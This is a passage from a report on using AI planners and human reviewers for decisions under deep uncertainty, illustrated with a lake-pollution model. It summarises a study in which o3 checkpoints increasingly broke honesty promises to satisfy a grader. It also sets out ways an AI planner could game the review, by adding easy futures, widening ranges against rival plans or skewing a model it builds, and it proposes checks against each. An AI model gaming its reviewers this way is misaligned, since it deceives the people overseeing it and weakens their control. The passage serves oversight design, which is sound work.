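Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. The first is to make the machine leave every unlisted attribute unchanged, so that any gain on the listed ones is a real gain. They concede that this is hard when the unlisted attributes are many and unknown. The second is to keep updating the objective. They show that this works if the machine wastes nothing, the person always lists the attributes that currently matter most, and the world changes slowly compared with how fast the person reacts. If the machine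 might be wasteful, the only sure way to avoid a loss is to switch it off at once.

Revising the metrics between rounds is a version of the second remedy, with the advantage that a plan can make the lake collapse in a simulation before anyone tries it on the real lake. This helps the reviewers only if someone notices the collapse, so the simulation should show them every variable it calculates, including those nobody chose as a metric. The simulation still cannot show effects on anything outside the model, such as a village downstream.

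### Planners that aim at the score

An AI planner given a complete list of metrics may still be trying to do something else. AI developers train many models by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the model's output and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model may learn to do the task well, or to work out what the grader rewards and supply that. As long as the grader rewards good work, an outside observer cannot tell which of these the model has learned.

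In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI found a way to distinguish models that follow their developers from models that follow the grader. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the second copy's documents, these preferences are reversed. The first copy should be more honest if the model follows its developers, and the second if it follows the grader.

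The researchers tried this on versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in one training run. In one test, the model could finish a coding task only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. A late version broke the promise 87 percent of the time when it had read that the grader rewards finishing, and 9 percent when it had read that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier version the figures were 40 and 24 percent, so what the model had read about the grader affected its behavior much more later in training.

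These versions of o3 had received no safety training, and the experiments mostly concerned programming, so the percentages are weak evidence of how a finished planning system would behave. The upward trend also varied from task to task. But the mechanism applies directly to an AI planner if its developers reward it for approval or for high scores on the reviewers' metrics, and the planner may then learn to tailor its plans to whoever scores them.

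Adding metrics narrows the gap between what the reviewers score and what they want, but a planner of this kind will exploit whatever gap remains. As a check, the reviewers could choose a few extra measures of the same objectives before the round, keep them hidden from the planner, and calculate them only after the plans are in. For example, they could publish the share of years below the threshold and hold back final-year pollution. A plan that did well on the published measure and badly on the hidden one would deserve a closer look. This suggestion is an inference from the o3 results and still needs testing on a planner.

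### Whether people can list their own objectives

All of this assumes that the reviewers know what they want. They may know but be unable to recall it, as Bond and colleagues found with business students in three experiments.

The first asked students to imagine choosing a business school, which they had all recently done. They listed every objective that mattered to them, then ticked the relevant ones on a master list of 28 and matched those to their own lists. Among the 62 students who completed the task correctly, the average student ticked 13.6 objectives but had thought of only 6.0 of them. Seventy-one percent had missed at least one of the five objectives they later ranked highest.

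In a second experiment, 70 executive students waited a week before giving their rankings, so that they would be less likely to favour ideas they remembered as their own. This time 35 percent had missed their most important objective.

More time did not solve the problem. In the third experiment, 28 students looking for summer internships had a week to list their objectives, with a reminder halfway through and encouragement to consult others. They still missed more than half of their objectives. On a nine-point scale of importance, they rated the ones they had missed at 6.8 and the ones they had thought of at 7.4.

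The students seem to have taken the rating seriously, because an objective that no student had mentioned, which the researchers added as an attention check, averaged only 2.9. Some students may still have ticked items on the master list only because they saw them there. A larger doubt is that results about personal choices may not carry over to a committee, whose members may fill some of one another's gaps. The researchers report a similar shortfall at a technology company where one of them had interviewed twelve executives about the firm's objectives.

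Bond, Carlson and Keeney tested several kinds of help in a follow-up, *Improving the generation of decision objectives* (2010). People listed more objectives, without a drop in quality, when they were given categories to think about, or when they were warned that they had missed important objectives and challenged to do better. Showing them sample objectives helped less. Bond and colleagues attribute the omissions to people not thinking broadly enough about the kinds of thing that matter and not thinking deeply enough within each kind. For the lake, the reviewers might work through headings such as money, health, wildlife, neighbouring towns and future residents, then go through them again on the assumption that something is missing.

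### Lists written by AI

A language model can produce a long list of objectives in seconds, which might help people who forget some of their own. Simon and Siebert (2025), in *ChatGPT vs. Experts*, tested this against six sets of objectives that professional decision analysts had developed and published, on subjects from evacuating large buildings to developing drugs. For each subject, they gave GPT-4o Mini a plain request and a detailed one that explained what makes a good set. They scored the twelve lists from 1 to 7 on nine properties, then asked at least one author of each original paper to review the scores.

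The individual objectives were mostly sound, with median scores of 6.25 for being understandable and 5 for being measurable. But the lists were poor overall, with medians of 2.75 for completeness and 2 for concision. A typical list had twenty items and still left out important ones. Neither list for building evacuation mentioned the risk to rescuers, and neither list for automated driving mentioned speed or comfort.

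Much of the clutter came from means objectives, such as minimising a self-driving car's response time, which matters because it makes the car safer. The detailed request told the model to leave these out, but it largely failed to do so. The extra guidance raised only 15 of 54 scores, most of them by half a point, and lowered six.

The most complete lists of objectives, scoring 6 and 5.5, were for energy policy at the US Department of Defense. The original analysts had taken those objectives from public documents, which the model had probably seen in training. Its lists are likely to be less complete for a lake town that has never written down its objectives.

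Better prompting made the lists less redundant but did not reliably make them more complete. On two of the six subjects, Simon and Siebert added a set of thinking aids to the request and then had an expert criticise the first draft. Scores for avoiding redundancy rose from 2 to 5 on one subject and from 2.5 to 5 on the other. Completeness rose from 3 to 4 on the first subject but fell from 5 to 4.5 on the second.

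GPT-4o Mini was a small, cheap model even when it was new, and today's systems are far more capable. Simon and Siebert also ran some of the requests through Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-2, which are now old too, and saw broadly the same pattern, although Gemini wrote shorter lists.

Later research has done little to update these findings. *Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models* (2026) compares AI-written criteria with criteria from human annotators, but the models it tests include the older GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5. It also uses another language model to judge which of several prompting methods comes closest to the human list, so even the best method could be far from that list. *CritLens* (2026) notes that work on building decision models with AI tends to assume the result is good enough to use directly.

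Current models very likely write better lists than GPT-4o Mini did, but we can't tell from the 2.75 how much better. Some of the shortfall will probably remain however capable models become, because a model cannot know what the people of a particular town value if they have never said so.

Ralph Keeney, who pioneered this kind of analysis, reviewed the two evacuation lists and thought they were "better than most individuals could create" but not fit for a serious analysis. People and models both leave things out, so it makes sense to combine their lists. Simon and Siebert propose doing so in four steps.

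1. *Brainstorm separately.* People write their list first, so that the AI's suggestions do not anchor them (a risk that extends well beyond this step). The AI then writes its own.
2. *Merge.* An analyst combines the lists and checks whether each item that appears in only one of them is essential and new.
3. *Refine.* The AI improves the wording and measurability of single objectives. People remove overlaps and means objectives.
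4. *Check the whole.* The decision makers confirm that the final set reflects what they care about, and go back a step or more if it doesn't.

Simon and Siebert demonstrate the procedure on the defence energy case, with an invented human list of nine objectives and an AI list of twelve. Six objectives appeared in both lists. The analysts kept three of the others, making a combined list of nine, which refinement reduced to six. For instance, "Maximize operational readiness" was removed because readiness matters only as a means to mission capability.

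The merge also dropped two objectives that were only on the human list, domestic jobs and political friction. That may have been right, but an analyst made the decision, and some people would care a lot about the jobs. If people have authority over the metrics, the reviewers should see every item the merge drops and why. They should also use a different AI system from the planner, because the planner could gain from a list that suits its plans.

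The demonstration shows how the steps fit together, but it cannot show whether they produce better decisions. Simon and Siebert leave that question to future trials in real organisations.

### Choosing the robustness criterion

The three invented plans below show how much the choice of criterion matters. Higher numbers are better, and nobody knows which future will occur.

| Plan | Future 1 | Future 2 | Future 3 | Average | Worst result | Largest regret |
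|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 6 | 0 | **5.3** | 0 | 4 |
| B | 7 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 | **3** |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | **4** | 6 |

Plan A has the best average. Plan C has the best worst result, which makes it the choice under the *maximin* rule. Plan B wins by *minimax regret*, the rule that picks the plan whose largest regret is smallest. To find the regrets, take the best result in each future, which is 10, 6 and 4, and subtract what the plan achieved. Plan B falls short by 3, 1 and 1, so its largest regret is 3. Plan C is safe but gives up 6 points if Future 1 arrives. (Regret depends on which other plans are in the table, so adding a plan can change the winner.)

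Two further rules let the reviewers set their own level of caution. The Hurwicz rule takes a weighted average of a plan's best and worst results. C wins if the best result gets less than a quarter of the weight, B wins if it gets between a quarter and a half, and A wins if it gets more than half. Starr's domain criterion counts the futures in which a plan reaches a set threshold, so the winner depends largely on the threshold the reviewers choose. If they require a score of 4, C wins because it passes in all three futures. If they require 6, A wins because it passes in two, while B passes in one and C in none.

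McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness Metrics*, show that all these rules consist of the same three operations. The first leaves each result as it is, converts it to regret, or marks it as a pass or fail. The second selects which futures to count, whether all of them or only the worst. The third combines the results for those futures into one number. Each operation corresponds to a question a reviewer can answer without mathematics.

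The first choice depends on what kind of failure the reviewers are worried about. If there is a firm requirement, such as a city having enough water, a count of passes fits best. If the worry is spending heavily on something that proves unnecessary, regret fits better. The second depends on how bad a failure would be. The worse the failure, the more weight the harshest futures should get. For the third, the reviewers say whether they care about typical performance or about how much it varies. The average is a natural default, but Singh and colleagues note that people facing deep uncertainty do not simply choose the highest expected value.

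A town can use different rules for different metrics. It might require the lake to survive at all three removal rates, since it cannot undo a collapse, and use regret for income. In the earlier comparison of three plans, only emissions of 0.01 meet the lake requirement. The regret calculation then shows how much income the town could lose by being this cautious. If the removal rate turns out to be 0.46, the town will have earned 0.17 when it could safely have earned 0.52. Some reviewers may find that too much to give up. They should see the figure before they vote, even if it does not change the rule for that round.

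The choice of rule often makes no difference. If one plan does at least as well as another in every future, it will also do at least as well on the average, the worst result and the largest regret. These three rules can disagree about two plans only if each plan does better than the other in some future. Software can calculate all three and show the reviewers whether they disagree. If they do, the rule that the reviewers chose before any plans arrived should settle the matter. A made-up table like the one above lets people find out how cautious they are before they judge real plans.

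### Reviewers who disagree on values

So far the reviewers have acted as one body, but people in a lake town want different things from the lake. One response is to keep talking until they agree. In *On Decision-Analytical Support for Wicked Policy Issues*, Linnerooth-Bayer (2021), of the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria, argues that participants may move closer together during such discussions but typically move apart again when they return to their own communities.

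In *Engaging Multiple Worldviews With Quantitative Decision Support*, Lempert and Turner (2020) did not try to resolve the disagreement. They used a new version of the lake model to define three worldviews, each with its own account of the problem, and found the best strategies for each one separately. They then judged each worldview's strategies from the standpoint of the others. The resulting table, which they call a utopia–dystopia matrix, shows what happens if a group gets its preferred policy and the world turns out to work as another group believed. Finally, they looked for adaptive strategies that each group could accept for its own reasons.

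For example, suppose three camps each favor one of the three constant-emissions plans. The first thinks the lake is resilient, with a removal rate of 0.46, and wants emissions of 0.03. The second thinks the rate is 0.42 and wants emissions of 0.02. The third thinks the rate is 0.38 and wants emissions of 0.01. The first camp's plan destroys the lake if either of the others is right. The third camp's plan always saves the lake, but it costs the town two thirds of its possible income if the first camp is right.

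Seeing this, the camps might agree to set emissions at 0.02 and cut them to 0.01 if measurements in the first twenty years show a removal rate near 0.38. According to the lake equation, the lake survives at all three removal rates. No camp has to give up its view of the lake, but the plan depends on measuring the removal rate in time.

A real case in Italy followed a similar course without the matrix. A small town at risk from landslides spent three years deciding what to do. Researchers grouped the views from 43 interviews into three stories. In one, people had overbuilt the mountain and should restore it with parks and trails. In another, heavier rain made concrete barriers necessary. In the third, money was short and it might be cheaper to move the few homes in most danger. The group behind each story worked out a plan with technical experts, and the groups then negotiated a compromise.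 Linnerooth-Bayer, who took part in the research, thinks the matrix could have helped with the negotiation, but asks whether such sophisticated tools might keep ordinary residents from taking part.

Worldviews combine beliefs about facts with judgements about what matters. *Decision-Making under Normative Uncertainty* (Zatarain Salazar, Biswas and Kwakkel, 2026) argues for separating the two. It uses *normative uncertainty* for disagreement about values, priorities and trade-offs, and reserves *deep uncertainty* for disagreement about models, probabilities and the boundaries of the problem. RAND's definition of deep uncertainty covers both. The distinction helps people see whether a deadlock calls for more evidence or for a discussion of priorities, and therefore who can help resolve it.

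Their own study tests climate policies against different ethical positions and different futures. They find that in highly aggregated climate-economy models, normative uncertainty can affect the recommended policy more than uncertainty about social and economic trends does. They recommend reporting each objective separately and testing whether a policy holds up under different weightings and ideas of justice.

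Reviewers can do the same by having the software evaluate every plan once for each group, using that group's metrics and criterion. If the same plan wins each time, they can approve it without settling their differences. If not, there may be a plan that nobody ranks first but everybody can accept. In the table of three plans, a bold reviewer who goes by the average prefers A, a cautious one who goes by the worst result prefers C, and both rank B second. The simulation can't show whether second place is good enough, so that depends on the approval rule.

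## Setting the uncertainty ranges

Once the reviewers have fixed their metrics and criterion, they need futures in which to test the plans. Defining these futures takes broad knowledge to name the uncertain factors, such as the lake's removal rate, and detailed knowledge of each factor to set the range over which it may vary.

### Naming the factors

If nobody lists a factor as uncertain, it stays in the model at whatever value the modeller typed in, which amounts to giving it a range of zero width. For example, the exponent q in the lake equation has been 2 in every calculation so far. With q = 2, a removal rate of 0.28 and the usual natural inflow of 0.02, the lake cannot absorb any emissions from the town. With q = 4, the sediment releases little phosphorus until the water is much dirtier, and the same lake could absorb emissions of about 0.067 a year indefinitely.

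Some factors become obvious only after a failure. In January 2014, a levee on the Secchia, a river in northern Italy, broke during a minor flood because animals had burrowed into it. Engineers who estimate the strength of levees usually model other causes, such as water pouring over the top or seeping through. Ciullo, Domeneghetti and colleagues (2022) studied flood protection in the same area in *Belief-Informed Robust Decision Making (BIRDM)*. Their uncertain factor was the water level at which each stretch of levee fails, which they let vary from the top of the levee to two metres below, without trying to list every cause. That range covers failures from burrows and from causes nobody has thought of yet.

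The town can put a wide range on the removal rate instead of listing everything that might lower it. AI systems can suggest further factors, though they overlook some too. The reviewers decide which suggestions to accept.

### How the range decides the verdict

For constant emissions, a short calculation gives the most the town can emit without ever tipping the lake. Pollution holds steady when the phosphorus arriving each year equals the lake's net removal, which is what it removes minus what its sediment releases. With q = 2, net removal at pollution level x is

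bx − x² / (1 + x²)

In a clean lake, net removal grows as pollution rises, because the lake removes a fixed share of a larger amount. At higher pollution levels, the sediment's release of phosphorus grows faster than removal does, and net removal falls back to zero at the threshold. The peak of net removal is the most phosphorus the lake can absorb in a year from all sources. If more than that keeps arriving, pollution can't settle at any level below the threshold, so it climbs until the lake tips.

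The peak is where the slope of the expression is zero:

b = 2x / (1 + x²)²

For b = 0.42, this gives x ≈ 0.234. At that level the lake removes 0.0981 a year and the sediment releases 0.0517, so the lake can absorb 0.0464. Natural inflow uses up 0.02 of that, which leaves 0.0264 for the town. The same steps give the other rows.

| Removal rate b | Pollution level at the peak | Most the lake can absorb | Left for the town |
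|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.0464 | 0.0264 |
| 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.0376 | 0.0176 |
| 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.0317 | 0.0117 |
| 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.0230 | 0.0030 |
| 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.0200 | 0.0000 |

Each drop of 0.01 in the removal rate lowers the town's allowable emissions by about 0.002, and at a rate one third below 0.42 the town can emit nothing.

If the reviewers insist that the lake survive in every future, the bottom of the range alone determines how much the town may emit. A range that starts at 0.35 allows emissions of 0.0117. Starting it at 0.30 lowers the limit to 0.0030, which cuts the town's income from polluting by about three quarters.

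A hydrologist may be fairly sure that the removal rate is at least 0.35 and almost certain that it is at least 0.30. Hydrological evidence alone cannot determine which figure the town should use, because that depends on whether the extra safety is worth three quarters of the income. This table depends only on the equation, so the reviewers can look at it before any plans arrive and see how much income their caution costs without knowing whose plan it favours.

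A range can also be so wide that no plan passes. *Impact of Scenario Selection on Robustness* (McPhail et al., 2020) used removal rates from 0.1 to 0.45, values of q from 2 to 4.5 and average natural inflows from 0.01 to 0.05. These ranges suited the paper's purpose of comparing methods. But with q = 2 and an inflow of 0.05, a lake with a removal rate of 0.42 tips even if the town emits nothing. A town that used these ranges and required the lake to survive in every future would have to reject every plan, including shutting down all its farms and industry.

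### Ranges that people give

When people are unsure of a number, they tend to give a range that is too narrow, which psychologists call *overprecision*. Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa measured it among Harvard business students in *A progress report on the training of probability assessors* (1982). The students gave ranges that they were 98 percent sure contained the answers to factual questions. About 43 percent of the answers fell outside those ranges, when only 2 percent should have.

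In *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman (2004) found that people's ranges were sometimes only 40 percent as wide as they needed to be. People did much better when they gave the low and high figures separately than when they gave a range all at once, perhaps because they thought about a different way of being wrong for each figure.

Specialists also set their ranges too narrow, but better questions help. In *Reducing overconfidence in the interval judgments of experts* (2010), Andrew Speirs-Bridge and colleagues asked epidemiologists and ecologists for the lowest realistic value, the highest, a best guess, and then how confident they were that the truth lay between the lowest and highest values. After the researchers adjusted the answers to a common confidence level of 80 percent, the ranges contained the truth 68 percent of the time, which is still too low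 but much closer than the students came.

The *IDEA protocol*, a procedure for groups of experts, builds on this way of asking. Its name stands for its four steps.

1. *Investigate.* Each expert studies the problem and answers the four questions alone.
2. *Discuss.* A facilitator shows everyone the answers without names, and the experts compare their evidence and reasons.
3. *Estimate.* Each expert answers again in private.
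4. *Aggregate.* An analyst adjusts the ranges to the same confidence level and combines them, usually by averaging.

As an example of the adjustment in the last step, suppose a hydrologist's best guess for the removal rate is 0.42, and she is 60 percent confident that the true value lies between 0.38 and 0.44. To reach 90 percent confidence, the analyst multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end by 90/60, which gives a range of 0.36 to 0.45. This wider range lowers the safe emission from 0.0176 to 0.0136.

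Averaging the experts' figures works better for making a good estimate than for a stress test. If one hydrologist puts the lowest removal rate at 0.30 and four others put it at 0.38, the average is 0.364, and if the range starts there, nobody tests the case that worried the first hydrologist. The reviewers could use the lowest figure that any expert can defend and keep the average as a record of what the group thinks likely.

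### Ranges that language models give

A language model might seem a cheaper alternative to the panel of experts. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 400 questions about personality traits, public health and jobs, such as what percentage of Germans score extremely high on conscientiousness. The researchers computed the answers from raw data so that the models could not just recall a published number. For each question, the models gave an estimate and a range that was supposed to have a 95 percent chance of containing the correct answer.

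The models' ranges contained the true value between 9 and 44 percent of the time, depending on the model and its settings. Larger models did better, with Claude Opus 4.5 succeeding on 42.6 percent of questions and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 on 9.5 percent. Longer reasoning did not consistently help. In a smaller trial, web search made the estimates worse overall, mainly for models that had been accurate without it.

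The models also tended to answer too low on the health questions, where their median answer was 18 percent and the true median was 40.3 percent. A model with the same bias about lakes would put the whole range in the wrong place, and comparing several copies of it would not reveal the error because their ranges would be similar.

An earlier study, *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025), tested models on Fermi questions, which call for a rough estimate built up from known quantities. Ranges that should have contained the answer 99 percent of the time did so 65 percent of the time on average. The researchers suggest that models behave as if they draw only from the middle of the possibilities they have inferred and neglect the extremes. Neglecting the extremes is a serious fault when the purpose is to test plans against bad luck.

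The business students' 98 percent ranges contained the true answer about 57 percent of the time, close to the models' 65 percent on Fermi questions. But the questions were different, so the figures don't show whether people or models set better ranges. Hobor and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Sun and colleagues that compares the two more directly. In that study, people became less biased as they grew more uncertain, while models became more biased. Newer models may well give better ranges, since more capable models did better in the 2026 test. Until someone measures this, a town shouldn't treat an AI system's narrow range as confirmation of a hydrologist's narrow range, because both tend to be too narrow.

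A model is also a poor judge of its own answers. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), researchers asked models how confident they were in each of the four options of a multiple-choice question. The four figures should total 100 percent, but the average total was about 135 to 243 percent, depending on the method, when the user supplied the answer, and about 198 to 315 percent when the answer appeared as the model's own. If this carries over to ranges, which nobody has tested, the reviewers should have a different system check the range, or present it to the model as somebody else's.

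### Correcting a range that is too narrow

Both studies of AI ranges found that a statistical correction called *conformal prediction* largely solved the problem. It measures how wrong a model has been on questions with known answers, then widens the model's new ranges to match. In the version that Hobor and colleagues used, the analyst divides the error on each of these questions by the width of the model's range, then finds the ratio that about 95 percent of the results do not exceed. The corrected range extends that ratio times the original width on each side of the model's estimate.

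Suppose a model estimates the removal rate at 0.42, with a range from 0.40 to 0.44, which is 0.04 wide. If the ratio is 2, the corrected range extends 0.08 on either side of the estimate, from 0.34 to 0.50. The largest emission that is safe across the whole range falls from about 0.022 to about 0.010, so the town loses more than half its income from polluting.

Hobor and colleagues found ratios of 2 to 5 and describe this as widening the ranges two to five times. Under their formula, these ratios make the ranges four to ten times as wide, because the original range extends only half its width to either side of its midpoint.

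The correction needs at least 15 questions with known answers for each model and subject. For a lake town, these could be about well-measured removal rates in other lakes. The same correction would work for a hydrologist willing to answer the questions. But it offers little protection if the town's lake is unlike the others, and it can't help with factors that have no known cases, such as how a new farming technology will spread.

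### DeLLMa

Some researchers give the model both tasks. *DeLLMa* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) describes a decision assistant in which a person states a goal, lists the possible actions and supplies background documents, and the language model does everything else. In the paper's farming example, the farmer wants the most revenue next year and lists the crops they could plant.

The model lists the unknown factors that could affect the goal and gives each a few plausible values, usually fewer than five. It rates each value on a six-point scale from "very likely" to "very unlikely". Software converts these ratings into probabilities and uses them to sample possible futures. The model then ranks combinations of an action and a future by how well they serve the goal. The software uses these rankings to calculate a score for each combination and recommends the action with the highest average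 score.

Liu and colleagues report that their method produces well-calibrated forecasts and that its decisions on farming and finance problems are up to 40 percent more accurate than those of competing methods. A farmer can also inspect the steps to see which factors the model included and how likely it rated each value.

In XLRM terms, this is close to the opposite of having an AI planner propose the levers. The person supplies the levers, and the model supplies the uncertainties and turns a stated goal into a measure. That may work for next year's crops, where a bad choice affects one season and people can soon check the forecasts against results. It suits the lake less well, because a removal rate that the model rates "very unlikely" contributes little to the average, even if the lake would permanently collapse at that rate. With only a few values per factor, the list can also miss the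 point at which a plan starts to fail.

DeLLMa also assumes that the factors vary independently, which keeps the calculation manageable. In a real lake, a wet period might wash in more phosphorus and also flush more out, so high inflow and high removal could occur together. Sampling the two independently would produce futures with high inflow and low removal that may never occur. Under a worst-case rule, those few futures could make every plan look unacceptable. The reviewers can ask the hydrologist whether such combinations are possible and exclude them if they are not.

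The first step of DeLLMa is still useful on its own. The reviewers could have a model list factors and values. They would then discard the probabilities and treat the list as suggestions.

### Letting an AI planner widen the ranges

Uncertainty ranges tend to be too narrow, so one option is to let the AI planner widen them but never narrow them. The town could then use the planner's knowledge without letting the planner remove futures in which its plans fail. Whether the rule works depends on the robustness criterion.

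If plans must succeed in every future, adding futures can't turn a failing plan into a passing one. The same is true if a plan's largest regret must stay within a limit, as long as the list of plans doesn't change.

The rule fails when the criterion counts the share of futures survived, as the planner's extra removal rate of 0.50 showed earlier. Adding easy futures can also get a plan past a fixed pass mark. Suppose a plan survives in 60 of 100 futures and needs 75 percent to pass. If the planner adds 100 easy futures and the plan survives in all of them, its total rises to 160 of 200, or 80 percent. The plan is then approved even though it is no safer than before, and the planner has followed the rule.

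The planner can also make a plan look safer by raising the top of an uncertainty range, without adding futures one by one. A plan with emissions of 0.02 is safe when the removal rate is at least about 0.39. If the software spreads futures evenly between 0.36 and 0.42, the plan is safe in just under half of them. If the planner raises the top of the range to 0.50, the plan is safe in more than three quarters. A criterion based on the average result has the same weakness, because adding good futures raises the average.

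One fix is to keep the reviewers' original futures as a separate group and require the plan to succeed in at least 75 percent of them, however well it does in the futures the planner adds. The software would report both results. In the example, the reviewers would see that the plan succeeded in 60 of the 100 original futures and all 100 of the added ones, so it would miss the requirement. They could then ask why the added futures were all so easy.

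Even under a worst-case rule, the planner could use added futures against competing plans. If it has proposed emissions of 0.01 and someone else has proposed 0.015, adding a removal rate of 0.35 eliminates the other plan but not its own. That addition might be reasonable, but a planner that kept widening the range could eliminate any plan it chose, and a removal rate of 0.25 would eliminate them all. The planner should therefore submit any wider range, with evidence, for the reviewers to approve.

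Human reviewers need to be able to narrow a range. If ten years of measurements show that the removal rate is above 0.38, continuing to test for 0.30 costs the town income for no benefit. The reviewers can do this between rounds, on the advice of someone who did not write the plans.

### What happened when researchers changed the futures

Analysts who work with deep uncertainty often spread their futures evenly over wide ranges because they believe this avoids judging which futures are likely. They call this approach *scenario-neutral*. *Can exploratory modeling of water scarcity vulnerabilities and robustness be scenario neutral?* (Quinn, Hadjimichael and colleagues, 2020) tested the idea on the Upper Colorado River Basin, where hundreds of people and organisations hold rights to limited water. The study used four sets of futures: one centred on recent history, one based on climate projections,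 one based on reconstructions of the distant past, and one spanning the ranges of the other three.

The sets disagreed about which factors mattered most and which water users were most robust. The rankings compared users rather than plans, but they would affect what a planner tried to protect and chose to monitor. Reed, one of the researchers, concludes in *Exploring How Our Models and Modelling Shape Scenario Discovery* (2020) that there is no strictly neutral way to explore such problems. According to Eos, the news magazine of the American Geophysical Union, the team recommends testing against several competing sets because nobody can know which is most plausible.

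The width of a range can also change which kind of plan performs better. McPhail and colleagues describe a 2012 study of airport planning in which a fixed plan did better than an adaptive one when future demand varied little, but worse when demand varied widely. A reviewer who sets a narrow range therefore favours fixed plans.

McPhail and colleagues' own experiment, on the lake problem, had a more reassuring result. They judged 4,611 emissions plans against 300 sets of futures, each containing 20 to 100 futures. Some sets covered the ranges evenly, some clustered around four contrasting futures, and some ran from the best conditions to the worst. Robustness scores often differed by more than 10 percent between types of set, but most robustness criteria ranked the plans in much the same order whichever type was used.

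This finding is limited to changes in the spread of futures within fixed ranges. A stable ranking is also of little help to a town that uses a pass mark. If the best plan survives in 84 percent of futures in one set and 76 percent in another, it ranks first in both sets but meets an 80 percent pass mark only in the first.

Rankings can also change, as Ciullo and colleagues found on the River Po. They used 4,500 simulated floods to compare doing nothing, raising the levees and strengthening them. At first they assumed that each levee was equally likely to fail at any water level within two metres of its top. They then tried 15 alternative assumptions about the levees' strength and looked at the five districts that flooded.

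In one district, strengthening the levees ranked first under the even spread, but raising them ranked first under all 15 alternatives. In two others, the best option switched between raising the levees and doing nothing, depending on how strong the levees were assumed to be. The best option stayed the same in the remaining two.

Ciullo and colleagues made this comparison without new simulations by reweighting each existing result according to how likely the new assumption made it. For example, a plan that survives in 50 of 100 equally weighted futures scores 50 percent. If an expert thinks each of the 50 failures is three times as likely as each of the successes, the failures count as 150 and the score drops to 50 out of 200, or 25 percent. Reviewers who disagree about probabilities can apply their own weights to the same results and see whether the disagreement matters. Reweighting cannot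 assess futures outside the original range, which is a good reason to start with a wide one.

The futures also affect which plans the planner writes, as Eker and Kwakkel found on the lake problem. *Evaluating the sensitivity of robust water resource interventions to climate change scenarios* reports that plans for a large reservoir in Tanzania differed in important ways when optimised under different groups of climate scenarios. In *Solving the robustness puzzle*, Huang, Sangiorgio and colleagues compared two ways of searching for plans in Australia and Italy. The first finds the best plans for each future separately, then tests them in the other futures. The second searches directly for plans that do well across all of them. The choice of method could matter a great deal when the futures varied widely, depending on the robustness criterion. A town that widens its ranges should therefore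 have the planner search again, since retesting the old plans may not be enough.

### Signs that a range is wrong

The reviewers can look for problems by finding the point at which each plan fails. A plan with emissions of 0.02 fails if the removal rate is below about 0.39. If the range goes no lower than 0.40, the plan passes every test, and the results don't show how close it came to failing. Software can search beyond the range to find the failure point, and the reviewers can then ask the hydrologist whether the removal rate could be as low as 0.39. The hydrologist can often answer that more easily than name the lowest possible rate.

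A range is also suspect when every plan passes or every plan fails, because the test then doesn't help anyone choose between them. The plans may all be good or all bad, but the range could be too easy or impossibly hard.

*Guidance framework and software for understanding and achieving system robustness* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2021) recommends ranking the plans again under other sets of futures when it is unclear which set to use. If the order barely changes, the choice of futures matters little and the decision is easy. If it changes, people have to use judgement, and may have to accept that they cannot tell which plan is most robust. This check can miss an error that all the sets share, so at least one set should come from someone who did not help make the others.

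Where records exist, the reviewers can test the method that produced the range. They can hide the last twenty years of inflow measurements, have the hydrologist or AI system set a range from the earlier years, and count how many of the hidden values fall inside the range.

Once a plan is running, new measurements provide the most direct evidence. If the town set 90 percent ranges for ten independent factors and then measured them all, about one should fall outside its range. Four or more would do so by chance only about one time in eighty, so the town should then suspect that the other ranges are too narrow as well. Even one measurement outside its range means the plan is operating in conditions nobody tested, and the reviewers should have it simulated again under those conditions without waiting for the next scheduled review.

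## Building and approving the model of relationships

Reviewers can require the lake to survive at a removal rate of 0.35, but the equation determines whether a plan meets that requirement. The proposed division doesn't assign responsibility for the equation. People, the AI planner, or a separate AI system could build it, or an AI system could draft it for people to approve.

### Four ways to assign the model

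Specialists who write a model by hand know what it assumes and where it stops applying. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, consider handwriting a model the best way to understand its assumptions, and note that engineers already do it for aircraft controllers. They doubt that it works for something as complicated as the world economy or a sensitive ecosystem, where a handwritten model may be too inaccurate. Writing a model by hand is also slow. A team modelling drug supply chains interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, according to the web page of *Safeguarded AI*, a British research programme run by ARIA. Human modellers also aren't always neutral. For example, a consultant working for the farmers may favour an equation that lets the farmers emit more.

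Letting the planner build the model would be the quickest arrangement, because it could extend the model whenever it proposed a new lever, but the model's errors could then favour the planner's plans even if the planner doesn't cheat. Suppose it tries a hundred plans against a hundred versions of the model and submits the pair with the highest score. Some versions will overstate how much pollution the lake can tolerate, and polluting plans score best in those. The winning pair is therefore likely to contain an error in the plan's favour, even if every version was a reasonable attempt.

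A separate AI system avoids this problem if it finishes the model before any plans exist. Its developers could reward it for predicting measurements, for instance by giving it twenty years of phosphorus readings and scoring its forecasts for the next ten. But a separate system may not be independent if it is a copy of the planner, which Drexler's open agency allows. The system might also produce an equation whose form nobody can explain.

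The most promising arrangement for the lake is to have an AI system draft the model and people approve it. The town then keeps most of the AI's speed and has somebody to hold responsible. But approval is worth little unless the approvers can find what is wrong with a draft, and a missing term is harder to notice than an incorrect one.

The arrangements also differ in who could alter the test once the plans are in.

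| Arrangement | Who could change the model after plans arrive | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People build it | The specialists | They already know whose plan a change would help |
| The planner builds it | The planner | It can adjust the model until its plan passes |
| A separate AI builds it | The separate AI, perhaps after the planner reports an error | The planner may report only errors that hurt its plans |
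| AI drafts, people approve | The approvers | They may accept a small late change without much thought |

### When a language model wrote the models

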